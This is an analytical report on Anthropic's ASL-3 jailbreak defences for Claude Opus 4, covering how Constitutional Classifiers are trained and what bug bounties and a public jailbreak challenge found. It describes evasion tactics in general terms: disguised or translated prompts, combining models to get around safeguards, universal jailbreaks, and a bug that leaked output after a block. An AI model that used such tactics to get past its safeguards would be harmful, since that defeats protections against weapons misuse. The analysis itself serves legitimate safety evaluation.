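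Experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill needed to turn theory into results. If it matters a lot, a written plan won't get a novice very far, and the remaining danger comes from a model that can help with each failure as it happens. If it matters little, a good plan may be most of what the novice needs. Anthropic's premise fits the first view better, and the Risk Report lists the disagreement as one reason Anthropic is uncertain how dangerous its models are.

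Outside research gives some reason to worry about shorter sessions, though it doesn't settle the question. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had access to several language models with novices who had only the internet. The 57 participants worked on biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with the models were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. These are large gains from less than two working days. However, solving problems at a computer is much easier than completing a physical project, and the study didn't test whether more weeks of help would have added anything.

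The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the models' best answers. A typical novice is therefore less likely to extract an excellent plan in one sitting, though better habits could remove this obstacle.

Zhang and colleagues also pointed out that attackers might combine several models to get around the safeguards of any one. This is a problem for the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a person who can get most answers elsewhere needs Claude only for the few questions on which other models fail, and a jailbreak for those doesn't have to be universal. Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Only 11% of them used Claude Opus 4, so this is weak evidence about ASL-3, but it suggests that other models would have answered many of the questions.

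AI agents, which perform multi-step tasks with little supervision, pose another challenge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that risks may grow as agents get better at planning and carrying out complex work across specialised tools. In Anthropic's threat model, a person asks dozens of questions over weeks. If an agent can do much of the planning and computer work from a few instructions, the person's part may be much shorter, though the laboratory work would still take time.

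### Attackers who are not novices

The CBRN-3 threshold is about people with basic training, so Anthropic asked what such people need, which may differ from what experts need. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised expert discussions that separated "risk from diffusion", where more people gain dangerous abilities, from "risk from amplification", where AI increases what sophisticated actors can do. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 safeguards mainly to address the risk from diffusion.

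Some later misuse may not fit that picture. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that scientific researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons. An account carried by WDBO, a Florida radio station, referred more cautiously to research that could have led to such weapons. Anthropic chose the cases in the report because they were notable and novel, so they can't show how common expert misuse is. But a trained scientist might need answers to only a few hard questions, and a defence that mainly targets universal jailbreaks is less certain to block those.

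### Why the classifiers covered only biology

The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but at launch the classifiers covered only biological ones. Anthropic disclosed this in a footnote to the Activation report and said it was considering extending them to some of the others. For the other three kinds, Claude Opus 4 therefore lacked the layer that Anthropic called central to its ASL-3 deployment protections. Anthropic already had a method for building such classifiers, since it had tested earlier ones on questions about chemical weapons.

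In the Risk Report, Anthropic put biological weapons with pandemic potential first because they could do so much damage that even rare attempts would add up to large expected harm. Lack of knowledge and skill also holds back potential attackers, and AI can help with both. Radiological and nuclear weapons depend more on access to materials, which a model can't provide. Chemical weapons are closer to biological ones in this respect, but Anthropic thought attackers would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give others a chance to detect the attackers before then.

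This is a convincing order of priorities, and narrow classifiers also interfere less with legitimate science. But the CBRN-3 threshold in version 2.2 of the RSP does not mention pandemics or a minimum scale of damage, and a model that significantly helps a novice make a chemical weapon would cross it. In the Activation report, Anthropic nevertheless claimed to be robust to misuse of the model's "CBRN-related capabilities" in general. That claim depends on its decision to defend only the most likely paths. The Deployment Safeguards Report is clearer about this limit. It assumes that attackers want the kinds of weapon the classifiers cover and says that protection against other approaches is lower.

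By February 2026, Anthropic had brought the threshold's wording closer to what the safeguards cover. The equivalent threshold in its industry recommendations covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic was still working with the US Department of Energy on the risk from nuclear weapons.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic has not published the detailed threat models, so readers don't know how many bottleneck steps the experts described, which of them a model could help with, or whether the experts agreed. Deloitte and SecureBio also helped Anthropic test its models, so they are informed but not entirely independent advisers. Anthropic could probably publish more without helping an attacker, such as how many experts it asked about short sessions and how their answers differed.

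Anthropic committed to watching for changes in its assumptions, including how long someone must use a model to benefit from it, how many potential attackers there are and how complex the path to a weapon is. If a change could seriously weaken the argument for its safeguards, the Responsible Scaling Officer has to investigate and act within 30 days. The list of threat variants has already changed once. In February 2026, Anthropic published a version with eight entries, one of which was new and redacted.

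## How the Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's main defence against universal jailbreaks is a pair of classifiers that run alongside Claude. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues published the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025, about four months before Claude Opus 4 launched. The classifiers are "constitutional" because Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a constitution, a written list of what to allow and what to block.

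Anthropic could instead have trained Claude itself to refuse more reliably, but Sharma and colleagues found in early experiments that training a model on successful attacks did not generalise well, for example from ordinary text to code. Anthropic can also update separate classifiers without changing how it trains Claude.

### From written rules to training examples

Anthropic sorted uses of Claude Opus 4 into three groups: prohibited, relevant to the threat but possibly permissible, and clearly permissible. The middle group is probably the hardest to handle, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask similar questions.

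Anthropic has not published those rules, but the paper includes an earlier set about chemical weapons. The harmful list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on them. The harmless list covers everyday chemistry, such as how soap and batteries work, and ordinary requests that have nothing to do with chemistry. It also includes crimes such as counterfeiting money, because these classifiers have one narrow job and Anthropic leaves other kinds of harm to Claude's refusal training and other safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter post about the paper, gives the example that the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

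A helpful-only model then writes the training examples. It generates questions for each category in the rules, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so another language model filters out the refusals.

Attackers disguise their questions, so Anthropic also varies the examples. It translates and paraphrases them, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, changes the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and combines several of these changes. Each example keeps its label because its meaning stays the same. Finally, Anthropic adds a pool of harmless prompts and answers that it collected from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

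Sharma and colleagues found that including examples generated from the harmless rules, instead of using only the contractor pool, improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by more than 40%. These examples help the classifiers catch attacks because Anthropic limits how many harmless requests the system may block. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry reaches that limit early, and Anthropic then has to make it more lenient towards everything, including attacks.

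### The training objective

Both classifiers start as language models that have had only their initial training on large amounts of text. Starting from a model that Anthropic had trained to be harmless gave worse results, probably because such a model tends to treat whole subjects, like explosives, as harmful, whereas the rules draw finer distinctions.

To train the input classifier, Anthropic puts the user's input into a template that asks whether it is harmful, and trains the model to predict the right reply. The output classifier has to produce a score after every token (a word or part of a word), so Anthropic adds a small component that converts the model's internal state at each token into a probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The question-and-reply format was more accurate for both classifiers, but Anthropic accepted a small loss of accuracy on outputs because the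 added component made token-by-token scoring simpler to implement.

For an answer of $T$ tokens, written $t_{1:T}$, with a label $y$ that is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The sum on the right trains the classifier to detect harmful answers. In it, $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$ is the classifier's estimated probability, after the first $T'$ tokens, that the whole answer is harmful. The binary cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}$, is a penalty that is small when the estimate is close to the label and large when it is confidently wrong. Since the penalty applies at every token, training rewards the classifier for recognising a harmful answer early. The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}$,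 is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. It acts as a regulariser, which helps to prevent overfitting, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

There is a further complication, because the system can't take back a decision to stop an answer. One brief spike in the score has the same effect as a score that stays high. Sharma and colleagues therefore changed the definition of the estimate gradually during training, from the score at the current token to the highest score so far:

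$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'}) = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'}) + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z_{\tau})$$

Here $z$ is the raw score at a token, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Using the highest score from the start could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token in each stretch of text would affect what the classifier learns.

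One drawback of penalising every token is that the label describes the complete answer, so a harmless introduction counts as harmful if the rest of the answer is. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later pointed out that if the same opening leads to a harmful answer half the time, this kind of loss pushes the opening's score towards 0.5, although nothing harmful has appeared yet.

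### What happens to one request

When a user sends a message, the input classifier scores it together with the earlier conversation. If the score is above a threshold, the system blocks the request. Otherwise Claude starts to answer, and the output classifier updates its score with each new token, based on everything Claude has written so far. The user keeps receiving text unless this score rises above a second threshold, at which point the system stops Claude.

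The output classifier scores the answer without the user's prompt, so it can miss a harmful answer that looks harmless without the question. Anthropic tried to address this by training the input classifier to block prompts that ask for an answer nobody could understand without the prompt. The two classifiers seem to complement each other. On a sample of prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise, about 14% got a harmful answer from Claude when it had only its refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both reduced it to 0.5%.

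The classifier checks each answer while Claude is writing it. Checking once at the end would be simpler, but the user would see nothing until the answer was finished. In the Claude.ai traffic that Sharma and colleagues sampled, the average answer was about 607 tokens long. If Claude wrote 60 tokens a second, an illustrative speed, the user would wait about ten seconds for the first word. Checking during writing avoids most of this delay. The classifier stores its work on the earlier tokens, so it only has to process each new one.

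The disadvantage is that the user may already have read something useful before the system stops the answer. To measure this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. If the output classifier had blocked an answer, they kept only the text up to the point where it would have stopped the answer. A language model judged 117 of the shortened answers harmful, or 1.17% of all the attempts. This suggests that the classifier usually reacts in time, at least for the kinds of attack tested. Stopping in time also depends on the software around the classifier. In a test of the prototype, a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

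### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, subject to three limits on false alarms:

- On conversations with several turns from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, the rate of false alarms could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points compared with Claude alone.
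- On single messages from WildChat, it could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse too much, it could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

The limits on ordinary use have to be strict because nearly all traffic is harmless. For example, if Claude received a million requests, 100 of them might be attacks. These figures are illustrative and don't come from Anthropic.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are attacks |
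|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 500 (0.05%) | 13.8% |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 4,000 (0.4%) | 2.3% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 20,000 (2%) | 0.5% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 15 more attacks and blocks 3,500 more harmless requests, or about 230 for each extra attack. Lowering it from medium to low catches only four more attacks and blocks another 16,000 harmless requests, or 4,000 for each extra attack. At some point, catching one more attack no longer justifies turning away so many chemistry students and biologists.

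Most of the requests the classifier blocks are harmless at all three settings, even though the classifier in the example is accurate. A single blocked request is therefore weak evidence that a user has bad intentions, and Anthropic would need to see a pattern of blocked requests before concluding that.

The example leaves out whether the missed attacks have anything in common. If they are scattered at random, a 5% miss rate is quite safe, because an attacker who needs dozens of answers will keep getting blocked. But if they all come from one universal jailbreak, an attacker who knows it can get every answer, even though the average miss rate is the same in both cases.

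### The automated results

Sharma and colleagues tested an updated version of their system, which guarded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded without the classifiers, compared with 4.4% with them.

The grading set a fairly low bar for a successful jailbreak. An answer could count if it covered only 25% of the topics in a helpful-only model's answers, provided that it included at least two harmful topics and actually answered the question. No single way of disguising the ten test questions got answers to all of them. This result is more relevant to universal jailbreaks than the 4.4% average is.

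Sharma and colleagues also compared their classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they gave written instructions for spotting harmful content but did not train for the task. They tested it with no examples, with 32 examples, and with step-by-step reasoning. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks than any of these versions, wrongly blocked fewer users and cost less to run, even though they were built from a smaller model.

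The 4.4% result is probably a little too good, because Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, and the test attacks appear to come from the same dataset. With only two thresholds, though, there wasn't much room for overfitting. The more serious problem is that the test used a fixed list of prompts, while a person who fails can study the response and try something else, so Anthropic also needed human red-teaming.

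The 4.4% figure may apply to a held-out set of 5,681 prompts instead of all 10,000, because Sharma and colleagues describe the attempts as held out, meaning that they used methods that were not among the variations in the training data. If so, the result is more impressive, because it shows that the classifiers can stop kinds of attack that Anthropic had not trained them on.

### Who gets blocked by mistake

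On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic noted that this increase was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out chance, but the true increase may still be above zero. At the same rate, a million conversations would include about 3,800 extra refusals.

These refusals mainly affect people who work in the relevant science. Sharma and colleagues tested 1,000 harmless WildChat conversations about chemistry. Claude alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the refusals. The classifiers wrongly blocked only 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder graduate-level test. A research chemist can therefore be blocked often even though the overall rate is 0.38%.

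Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers did not understand advanced chemistry well enough, and expected the problem to shrink as models improved.

### What the classifiers cost to run

The updated system needed 23.7% more inference compute, the computing power used to run a model after training. Sharma and colleagues estimated this from Anthropic's prices and the average length of 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai. Inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens, more than 30 times the length of the average answer, because they included the earlier conversation and any attached documents.

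Both classifiers were the same size, so checking the inputs accounts for about 97% of their estimated cost. Checking the outputs accounts for the rest, although the estimate assumes for simplicity that this check runs once on each finished answer. An obvious way to save money is therefore to spend less on long inputs, for example by using a small model to decide which exchanges need a closer look. Anthropic later did this in the successor system that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

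### From the prototype to the updated system

The first prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic because Sharma and colleagues had put robustness ahead of everything else. Anthropic also said it was expensive to run, probably because its classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded. Under the paper's cost method, two classifiers of that size would add roughly 90% to the cost of an average exchange if an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

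The prototype's refusal rate of 44% and the updated system's rate of 0.38% are not directly comparable, because the prototype's rules covered CBRN weapons in general and the updated system's covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's rules, the system wrongly blocked about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. This fairer comparison shows a reduction by a factor of about 25. This version also stopped more attacks than the prototype on a sample of the old red-teaming prompts, but those prompts had been written to beat the prototype, so they are a weaker test of its replacement.

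Most of the changes behind this improvement were simple. Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the harmless rules, generated more training data, added more variations and reset the thresholds. They built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. For the chemical-weapons system, they also dropped the training examples from automated red-teaming, in which a language model invents new attacks. The supposedly harmless examples it produced were too close to the harmful categories, which made the data noisier.

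### From research to production

Anthropic made three further changes before launching Claude Opus 4. It switched the focus to biological weapons, which it considered the greater danger. It also used smaller classifiers and aimed for fewer false alarms.

The constitution is designed to let Anthropic adapt the classifiers to a new subject. In principle, Anthropic only has to write new rules and generate new data, without collecting real examples of people asking about biological weapons. But good results on chemistry questions do not guarantee good results on biology questions, where the line between legitimate research and weapons work may be easier or harder for a classifier to learn. Anthropic therefore ran new tests on the biology classifiers before the launch.

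The other two changes make the system cheaper and less irritating to use, but they probably weaken it. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers are consistently more robust. A lower target for false alarms also means a higher threshold, which lets more attacks through. Outsiders had attacked Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers in a public challenge in February 2025, and Anthropic warned in the Deployment Safeguards Report that the production classifiers might be less robust than those results implied. Better training data could have made up for some of the difference.

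How much Anthropic gained in return is harder to say. In the Activation report, it wrote that it had reduced false positives "significantly" since the research phase and that the extra compute was "moderate", but gave no figures for either. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later provided some detail about a "last-generation" system, which had an input classifier built from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller output classifier. It refused 0.073% of production traffic in its first week, or about one request in 1,400.

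The system that Cunningham and colleagues tested was probably the launch system or something close to it. In their tests, it guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic also used to test its ASL-3 classifiers before the launch. But the researchers did not identify it as the launch system, and they wrote that its rules related to CBRN weapons, while the launch classifiers covered only biological ones.

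| | Prototype | Updated research system | Production system at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Probably Claude 3.5 Haiku for inputs and a smaller model for outputs |
| Model guarded | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude Opus 4 |
| Refusals on real traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than Claude alone | Probably about 0.073% |
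| Extra compute | Roughly 90%, by the estimate above | 23.7% | "Moderate" |

The refusal rates in the table are not strictly comparable. The 0.38 figure reflects a difference of about 19 conversations in a sample, while the 0.073% is a share of live requests and includes any that the system correctly blocked. Still, the gap is large enough that the production system almost certainly interrupted fewer people.

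Biologists probably encountered most of the remaining false positives. In an experiment on updating the classifiers, Anthropic reported that they wrongly flagged 17.9% of graduate-level biology questions before the update. This fits the earlier results on chemistry and helps explain why Anthropic needed a way to exempt scientists.

Anthropic's view of the research system also changed. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues presented a 0.38-point rise in refusals and 23.7% more compute as evidence that the method was practical to deploy. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the same increases had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. The later description seems more accurate, since Anthropic changed the system before deploying it, accepting some risk of weaker protection so that it would use less compute and be less intrusive.

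## What red-teaming found before launch

Anthropic made its classifiers smaller and less strict before it released Claude Opus 4, so it needed evidence that they could still stop a determined attacker. Outsiders attacked successive versions in three organised exercises between autumn 2024 and May 2025. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the first exercise, but one team did in the second. The third tested the ASL-3 classifiers themselves, but Anthropic published much less about it than about the others. Anthropic also ran automated tests on the nearly finished system and a small experiment on whether a working jailbreak would help a novice.

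### The invited bounty on the prototype

The first exercise was a bug bounty. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards that no customer had used yet. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (8 August 2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organisations, helped run this one.

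About 800 people applied. Anthropic had an older Claude model score their applications for effort, skill and ethics, and it invited 405 people in all. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 of them as active, meaning each sent at least 15 queries and was blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Over two months, participants attacked the prototype, the version that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, while it guarded the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

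Each tester had to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons. Sharma and colleagues chose questions whose answers would not be hazardous in themselves, and graded the answers with a rubric. To make a rubric, they had a helpful-only model answer the question several times, and a language model listed the details that recurred. Another model then scored each tester's answer by counting how many of those details it contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the helpful-only answers.

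Nobody passed all ten questions. The testers submitted 113 reports, of which Sharma and colleagues analysed 85 after removing those that were invalid, off topic or superseded. Nine reports passed more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, no report passed more than five, and the best tester passed six across all their reports. One report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak had worked because of the software bug that let extra text through after the classifier flagged an answer.

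Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes. Some of these were probably less useful to an attacker than their scores implied. When Sharma and colleagues read the high-scoring answers, they found many that contained the expected details without enough context for anyone to act on them. On a sample of the testers' prompts, a helpful-only model gave a harmful enough answer only about 16% of the time, so most of the prompts would have been of little use to an attacker even without safeguards.

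The system is usually said to have survived over 3,000 hours of attack in this test, which is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs to work out when each tester was active, then calibrated the result against the hours that 69 testers reported in a survey. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Using the low end seems sensible because people may exaggerate their own hours.

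This is good evidence that the method can work, but weaker evidence about any system Anthropic could sell, because the prototype was so strict. The testers also earned their money as soon as an answer reached half the helpful-only score, so they had little reason to look for better attacks.

### From test questions to a weapons project

Sharma and colleagues tried to estimate what these results would mean for a long project. In their simplified model, a project consists of $N$ steps, and the attacker must succeed at every one. With a fully detailed answer, the attacker completes a step 95% of the time, and with a half-detailed answer, 50% of the time. Based on the best tester's results, they assumed that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail for 60% of steps and half detail for the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then

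$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

The chance of completing all $N$ steps of the project is $0.77^N$ with the classifiers and $0.95^N$ without them. For 10 steps, the chance is about 7% with the classifiers and 60% without. For 50 steps, it is about two in a million with them and 8% without, a reduction by a factor of roughly 36,000. Sharma and colleagues simulated the 50-step case and reported a median reduction by a factor of about 100,000.

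They called the model illustrative, and its results depend heavily on the assumption that the attacker gets only one try at each step. Suppose instead that the attacker notices every failure and can retry each failed step once with the same odds. The chance of completing a step rises from 77% to about 95% with the classifiers, and from 95% to 99.75% without them. Over 50 steps, the attacker then succeeds about 7% of the time with the classifiers and 88% without them. The classifiers still reduce the attacker's chance of success, but by a factor of about 13 instead of tens of thousands.

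A novice might not notice a failure until much later, and repeating a laboratory step can take weeks, so the truth is probably somewhere in between. The model supports the general idea that somewhat worse answers can do a lot of damage to a long project, but it doesn't support any particular number.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet while it was guarded by a version of the classifiers that covered chemical weapons. Participants had to answer eight questions in order. A language model compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and let the participant move on if the two shared enough details.

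On 13 February, Anthropic added the challenge's results to its post about the classifiers. It reported that 13,960 people tried the challenge and spent more than 10,000 hours on it, but only 339 passed the first question. Anthropic based its main statistics on those 339, who spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 conversations with the system. This is a reasonable way to exclude people who were just curious, but it also excludes anyone who tried hard and still failed the first question.

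Four of the 339 passed all eight questions, each on the sixth or seventh day. One of the four was a team of two. In the Deployment Safeguards Report, Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours and that the average was 50.

Anthropic judged that only one of the four winners had found a universal jailbreak. A second winner's jailbreak was borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and the participant had to supply parts of the last answer. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* described the other two as having used several individual jailbreaks. Anthropic had promised $10,000 to the first person to pass and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak, and it paid the four winners $55,000 in total. It announced the prizes only on the third day, which makes the system's resistance over the first two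 days less impressive.

The 50-hour average covers only the four people who passed the whole challenge, and only one of them found a clearly universal jailbreak. It leaves out the 335 who tried and failed, so it doesn't measure how long a universal jailbreak takes to find. All the participants together spent about 3,700 hours, or 925 for each full pass, to produce that one universal jailbreak. Fifty hours may still be a fair guess for a skilled attacker, but a typical attacker would probably spend much longer or give up.

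This system was probably weaker than the prototype, since Anthropic had since made the classifiers far less restrictive, but the two tests don't establish this. Testers found no universal jailbreak in the prototype in 4,720 hours, but there would be a nearly 30% chance of that result even if they could find one per 3,700 hours, as in this system. The tests also differed in the questions they used and in how much feedback participants received.

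Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could check each answer with the grader immediately, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them after the first successful attacks.

The feedback does seem to have mattered. On the sixth question, the successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of it. Even after passing seven questions, none of them passed the eighth in under three hours. Each new question therefore took further work, even for participants whose jailbreaks had succeeded on earlier ones. At three hours a question, the illustrative 30-question project from earlier would take 90 hours instead of 300.

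The grader made some mistakes, but they had little effect. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question, but most participants ran it again. Anthropic found that a corrected grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. Anthropic also regraded the answers of the two participants who had passed seven questions but not the eighth.

This result might not have passed the stricter red-teaming test in version 1.0 of the RSP, because a team succeeded within a week, though the answers were arguably not useful enough to count. Version 2.0, which was in force by then, had looser wording, and one success among 339 serious participants fits it much better.

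### What the rubric scores show

To measure how much the jailbreaks degraded the model's answers, Anthropic compared the average rubric score of the passing answers to each public challenge question with a helpful-only model's average score. The last column below is calculated from Anthropic's figures.

| Question | Mean score of passing jailbreaks | Score needed to pass | Mean helpful-only score | Jailbreak score as a share of helpful-only |
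|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6.2 | 6 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5.0 | 5 | 7.2 | 69% |

Anthropic wrote that the helpful-only score is "consistently much higher" than the jailbreak score. This is true of seven questions, but on the second question the jailbreaks scored higher, at 4.8 compared with 4.4 for the helpful-only model.

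The exception probably doesn't mean that jailbreaking improved the model. An answer to the second question needed 4 points to pass, which is 91% of the helpful-only average. The jailbreak column includes only answers that passed, while the helpful-only column presumably averages all answers. When the pass mark is so close to the overall average, the passing answers can easily have a higher average.

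The same selection affects the other rows. On six of the eight questions, the average passing jailbreak scored no more than 0.2 points above the pass mark. On the eighth, it scored exactly the pass mark, so practically every successful answer must have barely passed. Participants moved on as soon as they passed a question, and Anthropic acknowledged that this probably explains much of the gap. The scores therefore mostly reflect where Anthropic set the pass marks, and don't show how good the answers could have become if participants had kept going.

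Question 6 is slightly more informative, because the passing answers averaged two points above the passing mark and still reached only 63% of the helpful-only score. But one question is limited evidence. The rubric also counts details without measuring how useful the whole answer is, so an answer with 63% of the details could be nearly as useful as the helpful-only answer or could lack an essential step.

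### The pre-launch bounty

The third exercise was the closest to the real system. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited researchers, including participants from the first bounty, to attack an unreleased version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The top reward was now $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak on CBRN topics. Anthropic identified these as the ASL-3 classifiers in the Activation report. The bounty ran until 18 May, four days before the launch.

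Anthropic did not publish how many people took part, how many hours they spent or how many questions they answered. It reported only that this bounty and other red-teaming had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", for which it had found effective fixes. In most cases the jailbreaks produced much worse information than an unguarded model would, though Anthropic added that "this has varied".

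That last phrase matters because Anthropic's approach aims to make highly effective universal jailbreaks rare. Elsewhere in the Deployment Safeguards Report, Anthropic wrote that intensive red-teaming had found only a very small number of such jailbreaks, and that all of them appeared to degrade the model. Anthropic added in a footnote that a jailbreak might still count as highly effective if the degradation is minor, and that it is often unclear whether the degradation is minor. So Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 without knowing for certain whether its testers had already found a highly effective universal jailbreak.

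The bounty also tested the classifiers with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 is more capable, so the same jailbreak might produce better answers from it. But the classifiers screen the text whichever model writes it, so much of what the testers learned probably applies to Opus 4 too.

Several organisations tested the classifiers outside these bounties. Anthropic thanked the British government's AI Safety Institute and the companies Haize Labs and Gray Swan for attacking prototypes. Cunningham and colleagues thanked the same British institute, its American counterpart and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing later versions. Neither of the May 2025 reports gives separate results from these groups, which would be valuable because nearly all the published figures come from Anthropic.

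### Automated tests of the release candidate

Anthropic also ran automated tests on its release candidate, the version it expected to ship. A question counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped the prompt or the model's answer.

| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a public benchmark of virology questions | 72.3% |
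| Queries from an internal trial about planning a biological attack | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions, altered in ways known from earlier jailbreaks to make 10,000 examples | 99.7% |
| Attacks from an earlier bounty that draw out at least half the detail of a helpful-only answer | 98.3%, against 93.1% for an earlier system |

The first three rows test coverage, meaning whether the classifiers recognise dangerous biology when nobody has disguised it. Two of the figures are low, but Anthropic did not expect to block everything in the public benchmarks. Their creators left out the most dangerous questions because publishing them would be hazardous. WMDP describes itself as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and VCT excludes some clearly hazardous information. A legitimate scientist might ask many of the remaining questions, so a classifier that blocked all of them would be too strict.

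This explanation is convincing, but it makes the two results hard to interpret. Without knowing how many of the questions the classifiers ought to block, nobody can tell whether 64.6% is too low, too high or about right. If most VCT questions are legitimate, blocking 72.3% of them would hinder virologists' legitimate work. The 100% on the internal trial is more relevant, because those queries came from people trying to plan an attack of the kind Anthropic worries about. But unlike a real attacker, those people may have had no reason to disguise their questions.

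The last two rows cover robustness to disguised questions. For these tests, Anthropic used answers from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and left out alterations so complicated that even a helpful-only model could not answer. A rate of 99.7% means about 30 failures in 10,000. A single alteration that worked on all 25 questions would cause only 25 failures, so the result is compatible with one universal jailbreak. Anthropic could settle whether there was one by publishing how the failures were distributed.

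The comparison in the last row is probably the most useful automated result, because it links the system that shipped to one that people had tested heavily. The earlier system had withstood thousands of hours of human attack without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. It missed 6.9% of the attacks in this comparison, while the release candidate missed 1.7%. That is some reassurance that making the classifiers smaller had not weakened them.

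The link is not very strong, however. The attacks came from people trying to beat an early version, and people trying to beat the release candidate would have attacked it differently. Anthropic may also have trained the release candidate on some of these attacks, in which case part of the improvement would come from training on the test.

### The trial of one jailbreak

The 16-hour planning trial mentioned earlier was Anthropic's most direct test of whether a jailbreak would help a real attacker. Anthropic recruited 24 novices with scientific or technical training but no biology experience and asked them to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

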